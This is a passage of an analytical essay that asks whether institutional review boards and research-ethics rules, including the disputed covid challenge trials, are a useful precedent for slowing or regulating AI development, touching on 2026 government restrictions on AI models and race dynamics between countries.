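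So far this history suggests that such restraint lasts, even when many of the people who run it are unhappy with it. Greg Koski, a former head of OHRP, has called for "a complete redesign." Yet the Common Rule hardly changed for 26 years, and the revision that followed left the boards in place. The present plan would narrow their work without abolishing them. The department could not easily abolish them by regulation, because Congress required boards in the 1974 act. There is also some pressure for stronger protection. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI makes it easier to identify people from supposedly anonymous data, and suggests that Congress consider whether the rule protects people well enough when developers use their records to build AI.

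But the plan also shows that a government can try to speed up research by loosening the rules for low-risk studies, without repealing anything. If it succeeds, the boards may survive for decades while causing much less of the delay that Grace and Alexander complained about.

### The benefits nobody counts

Alexander compares his estimate of deaths with a very small number of lives saved. Whitney could find only five people who had died unexpectedly in research in the past 25 years, or about two per decade, and no good evidence that such deaths were more common before enforcement tightened in the late 1990s. Other deaths may never have reached the news.

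These figures cannot show how many deaths the boards prevent. The five people died while boards were reviewing research, so theirs are deaths the system failed to prevent. The comparison with earlier years is more useful, but it tests only the stricter enforcement that Whitney wants to reverse, which began after boards had been at work for more than two decades. Measuring what the boards achieve would require comparing research with boards to similar research without them.

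Some evidence suggests that parts of the process protect people badly. Louis Lasagna and Lynn Epstein gave people consent forms of three lengths for an imaginary experiment and tested what they had understood. Those who read the shortest form scored twice as well as those who read the longest, and were more likely to notice when their own medical history made the drug dangerous for them. In a survey of 144 research subjects, most thought the consent form existed to protect the scientist and the institution from liability. Long forms may therefore delay studies without making anyone safer, but these findings don't show whether a board's other work, such as spotting an unsafe dose, is worth the delay.

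Whitney admits that both sides lack evidence. There is no national record of abusive proposals. He says some boards take pride in improving the science of the studies they review, but he knows of none that has let outsiders check whether its suggestions helped. Boards decide in private, so neither the public nor other boards can judge whether a rejection was right.

A full record of rejections would still understate the benefits of review, because researchers plan their studies with the board in mind. If someone drops a dangerous idea because no board would approve it, there is no rejection to record. The medical researcher who had never had a project refused thought one reason might be that the team always considered consent when designing a study.

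## Does the precedent carry over to AI?

### The case that AI Impacts investigated

By 2023 Grace's organization, AI Impacts, was studying examples like those in her essay. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. A companion list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, mentions scientific studies that the burden of IRB and GDPR compliance prevented, but only among the plausible cases that AI Impacts had not investigated.

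The closest case AI Impacts investigated is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect consenting volunteers. In the last stage of an ordinary vaccine trial, tens of thousands of people receive a vaccine or a placebo, and researchers wait for some to catch the disease. A challenge trial can test a vaccine with a few hundred people because researchers expose all of them to the virus.

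AI Impacts estimates that the lack of challenge trials for covid vaccines cost between $1 trillion and $10 trillion and led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. It attributes these losses to the incentives of review boards. Rick Korzekwa, summarizing the case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023), was more cautious. He wrote that challenge trials might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month and saved "many thousands of lives."

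The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study estimating that challenge trials would have saved one to eight months and between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life. The higher figure is exactly eight times the lower one, so the range seems to reflect only how many months the trials would have saved. If each person who died lost about ten years of life, the estimate equals 72,000 to 576,000 deaths. The trials would have prevented none of these deaths if they would have saved no time.

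### Who decided against covid challenge trials

Challenge trials of Covid-19 vaccines might well have saved no time, judging by the history in Rosenheck (2022), *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*. In March 2020, three academics proposed replacing the last stage of testing with a challenge trial. But researchers first had to manufacture a suitable strain of the virus, find facilities, obtain approvals and work out the dose. Estimates of how long this would take ranged from a few months to more than a year. The US government spent over $18 billion on testing and manufacturing vaccines in the ordinary way. Pfizer and Moderna began their large trials on July 27, and the virus was spreading so fast that both had results in November.

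Pfizer and Moderna told Congress in July that they did not intend to run challenge trials. Johnson & Johnson was further behind and feared that infections would dwindle before it could finish an ordinary trial, so it paid for a strain in the Netherlands. It dropped the idea when its ordinary trial went quickly. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) also paid for a strain and had a researcher write a protocol, but Anthony Fauci, who led its infectious disease institute, called challenge trials a "Plan C or D." The British government provided £33.6 million, and its partners infected their first volunteers in March 2021, after regulators had authorized several vaccines.

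Company executives and government officials made the decisions about these trials, and Rosenheck does not describe a review board refusing any of them. This undermines AI Impacts' explanation and Alexander's claim that boards probably killed tens of thousands of people by blocking covid challenge trials. In his follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander himself says "the government" wouldn't let volunteers take part.

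Research ethics may still have influenced decisions before anyone applied to a board. NIH leaders cited ethical problems as well as doubts about speed, and a company that expects a hard review may never draw up a proposal. Supporters of challenge trials also argue that the world was lucky, because a trial that was ready to run could have saved many lives if the first vaccines had failed. But the companies' caution does not fit AI Impacts' own definition well. Johnson & Johnson was partly protecting itself, since a volunteer's death would have hurt its reputation, and Pfizer had little reason to think that a challenge trial would get its vaccine to market sooner.

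Challenge trials are also more common than the covid story suggests. Korzekwa counts at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, involving 25 pathogens. Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* describes them as standard practice for testing vaccines against diseases such as malaria and dengue, and as indispensable in developing the R21 malaria vaccine.

### Norms, blame and profit

Korzekwa's broader lessons also draw on nuclear power and geoengineering. The main one is that social norms can restrain a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules back them. He thinks that if Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of the FDA, it would have lost its standing among doctors, which would have hurt it more than a fine, and it might not have survived as a company.

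Korzekwa also points out that people blame a regulator who approves something that goes wrong, but give little credit for a good approval and seldom notice when the regulator blocks something good. This gives regulators a strong reason to be cautious however much money is at stake, because the gains go to others. He sees no particular reason why this would work differently for AI, though he is unsure whether AI regulators would have such incentives.

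The same pattern can arise inside technology companies. An employee of a large one told Astral Codex Ten that dozens of people could block a simple feature over the color of a button, and that none of them had an incentive to hurry. Alexander suggested that an established company has more to lose from a crash than it can gain from one more feature. The opposite is true of a startup, and perhaps of a company that believes a rival is about to overtake it.

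Korzekwa's biggest doubt is whether anyone in his cases was strongly tempted. Getting vaccines two months earlier would have been worth a great deal to the world, but Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned much more, since demand was not changing that quickly. He could not tell whether the temptation in his cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. AI developers more clearly expect to keep much of the value. Korzekwa cited Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, and he expected the profits from AI to be easier to capture than those from nuclear power or geoengineering. The restraint seen in his cases might therefore fail in AI, where several companies stand to make a fortune.

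### Rich companies and poor researchers

As a precedent, research on humans has a similar weakness. Whitney's friend in gene therapy has little trouble with boards, whereas the scientists Whitney speaks for are lucky to put together a budget in the millions. A hundred hours of paperwork can end an unpaid doctor's questionnaire study, but it would be a negligible expense for a company that trains leading AI models. If review mainly slows people who can't afford to deal with it, those companies are among those it would slow least.

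Grace could reply that drug companies are also rich but still have to wait for the FDA. According to Korzekwa, they spend billions of dollars a year on trials. They can hire people to fill in forms, but they cannot buy permission to sell a drug that has not passed its trials. A rule that restrained AI companies would also have to withhold permission until they met some standard. The FDA is therefore a better precedent than a review board for anyone who wants to slow a wealthy industry.

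### Whether AI companies could ignore the rules

Review boards get much of their power from federal funding, and Alexander doubted in 2023 that a similar system could bind AI companies. On Astral Codex Ten, he imagined OpenAI saying that it took no federal money, could publish its findings online and did not care about the FDA. He did not know whether any branch of government could require review regardless of who paid for the research.

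In June 2026 the U.S. government also used export controls to restrain an AI company. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the June 12 order suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy in Focus. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had agreed to more safeguards.

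Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gave way to pressure from the administration and at first released its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations that the government had vetted. In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for such releases, which Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls "voluntary" in name only. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) also calls the result a de facto licensing system. The government had not published the framework by October, so it was unclear which models it covered.

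Alexander was probably right that AI companies could ignore a board whose only sanction was the loss of federal grants. But the events of 2026 show that the government can restrain them by other means. It is less certain how far this power extends. The June order cut off access to two finished models, whereas a review board decides whether research may begin. Egan (2026), in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, discusses the legal questions that the "unprecedented" controls raised. Restricting research could be harder, because the First Amendment protects scientific publications. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that it is unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are also speech, but that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections either way.

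The government also acted without published criteria, which review boards have to follow. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes case-by-case interventions "without clear rules." A critic quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were not very frightened of Anthropic's models and were punishing the company for an earlier dispute over military use. If the critic is right, the order is good evidence that the government can stop an AI company, but not that it can recognize a dangerous model.

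### Harm to people outside the study

The Common Rule excludes the long-range effects of applying research from a board's review. A board that followed it would therefore have to disregard Grace's main worry, that a finished AI system could kill people who took no part in the research. In many cases the board would have nothing to review, because a company can train a model without experimenting on anyone.

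This matters little to the precedent, since a government that wanted to regulate AI could write different instructions. Korzekwa raises a harder problem, which is that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, whereas the risks of past technologies mostly grew with the amount that people built. For someone worried about nuclear waste, two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so rules that stopped nine out of ten plants would prevent most of the waste. Stopping nine out of ten AI developers might only change who built the dangerous system, and when. Korzekwa concludes that even as much restraint as there was with nuclear power might not be enough for AI.

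Grace's partial answer is that real obstacles have finite effects, which can still be worth having. She thinks people who worry about AI tend to have a bad mental habit of treating any delay that isn't permanent as worthless, and any rule that would miss some dangerous project as useless. A two-year delay could be valuable if researchers used the time to make AI safer. But review boards are not evidence of whether researchers would do so, since a board only holds up the study in front of it.

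### Rival countries

Grace responds to an objection she attributes to Alexander, that less careful countries will get ahead if the United States slows down. She replies with simple games. In one, two players each decide whether to build AI, and a player who builds gives up 1 unit. If either builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe in which both lose 10 units. If there is no catastrophe, a lone builder takes 10 units from the other player.

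Each player does best by copying the other. If the rival holds back, a player who builds can expect to lose 1 unit, while one who also holds back loses nothing. If the rival builds, a player loses 6 units by building and 10 by holding back.

The result depends on *p*, the chance of catastrophe. A lone builder's expected payoff is 9 − 20*p*, so a player whose rival holds back should also hold back if *p* is above 45 percent. If the rival builds, the expected loss is 10*p* + 1 from building and 10 from holding back, so building is better unless *p* is above 90 percent. Grace says she made the numbers up, and under them a catastrophe is no worse than losing to the rival. If it is ten times worse, the 45 percent threshold drops to about 8 percent, but the 90 percent threshold does not change. Even players who greatly fear a catastrophe may therefore build if they expect their rival to.

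Grace also has the impression that countries with quite different cultures have historically settled on similar caution about many of the technologies on her list. For example, China imprisoned the person who edited babies' genes there. The covid trials fit this pattern at first. Slow Boring's *The case for vaccine challenge trials* notes that no government had used challenge trials when regulators approved the first vaccines. Britain did a few months later, though by then there was little competitive advantage in it.

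Research ethics is hard to use as an answer to the objection because China gains almost nothing when an American board delays a survey. Countries can therefore be equally cautious about surveys without having to trust each other. They face much more pressure to abandon that caution with AI. Stratfor warned that the American limits on new models could give Chinese rivals a victory, and the article in Foreign Policy in Focus argued that the June order was hard to sustain while similar models were available elsewhere. However, the government lifted the order only after Anthropic had accepted more safeguards, so officials may have lifted it simply because they got what they wanted.

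### Review boards for AI

Evidence that rules slow research doesn't show whether review boards would make AI safer, so someone can accept it without wanting boards for AI. The people who have suggested such boards are also worried about different dangers. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that social media and generative AI constantly experiment on their users, which is close to the problem that institutional review boards were set up to address. Korzekwa, who thought "IRB-like models for AI safety" worth considering, was concerned with dangerous AI in general.

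Korzekwa's case for review boards starts from the difficulty of writing a precise rule for AI. It soon becomes obvious that someone is building a nuclear power plant, but a data center that is training an AI may look much like one that is updating a search engine. A regulator may also want to control both the development and the release of a model, as happens with drugs, and it is hard to define in advance which abilities a half-trained model must never have. In a discussion of his findings, Korzekwa argued that a board depends less on such definitions because its members can judge each case. He conceded that this only moves the problem, since the members would have to know what to look for.

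Institutional review boards disagree even about rules that are decades old, and an AI board would have to judge the risks of systems that nobody had built before. Its members might also need to rely on the developers' staff for expertise, which would make it harder to refuse approval.

Stanford University has tried something similar on a small scale. Its Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein, Levi and colleagues described in 2021, covers the harm to society that ordinary boards have to ignore. Applicants for certain AI grants had to describe the risks of their projects and how they would reduce them, then revise these plans with a panel of faculty from several fields before they could receive the money. After a year, all the researchers who responded to a survey were willing to go through the process again, and 58 percent said it had influenced the design of their project.

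These results suggest that researchers can tolerate a review of social harm and sometimes change their plans because of it. They don't show that the changes made anything safer. People who depend on a grant program may also be reluctant to criticize it. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the choice of people to consult, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. It controlled the researchers' funding, the kind of power that Alexander thought would be useless against a company like OpenAI.

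An AI board would also need some protection against asymmetric blame. One idea, raised on the podcast Clearer Thinking, is to let review boards, which are often "all brakes and no gas," speed up research as well as stop it. A reader of Astral Codex Ten described how Google handles a similar conflict. A committee decides how often a product may crash, and the people responsible for that target must object if it crashes too rarely as well as too often, because too few crashes mean the engineers are being too careful. This works for websites because they crash often and recover, but it would be reckless for a system that might do irreversible harm the first time it failed.

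People can also draw the opposite lesson to Grace's from review boards: rules burden harmless work and miss real danger. The clinical researcher who told Astral Codex Ten about the neglected liver tests concluded that obstructive review offers "the illusion of safety." Grace's own survey illustrates the problem, since it counted as human-subjects research under the Common Rule's definition, while a company training the kind of system she asked about might not have to consult a review board.
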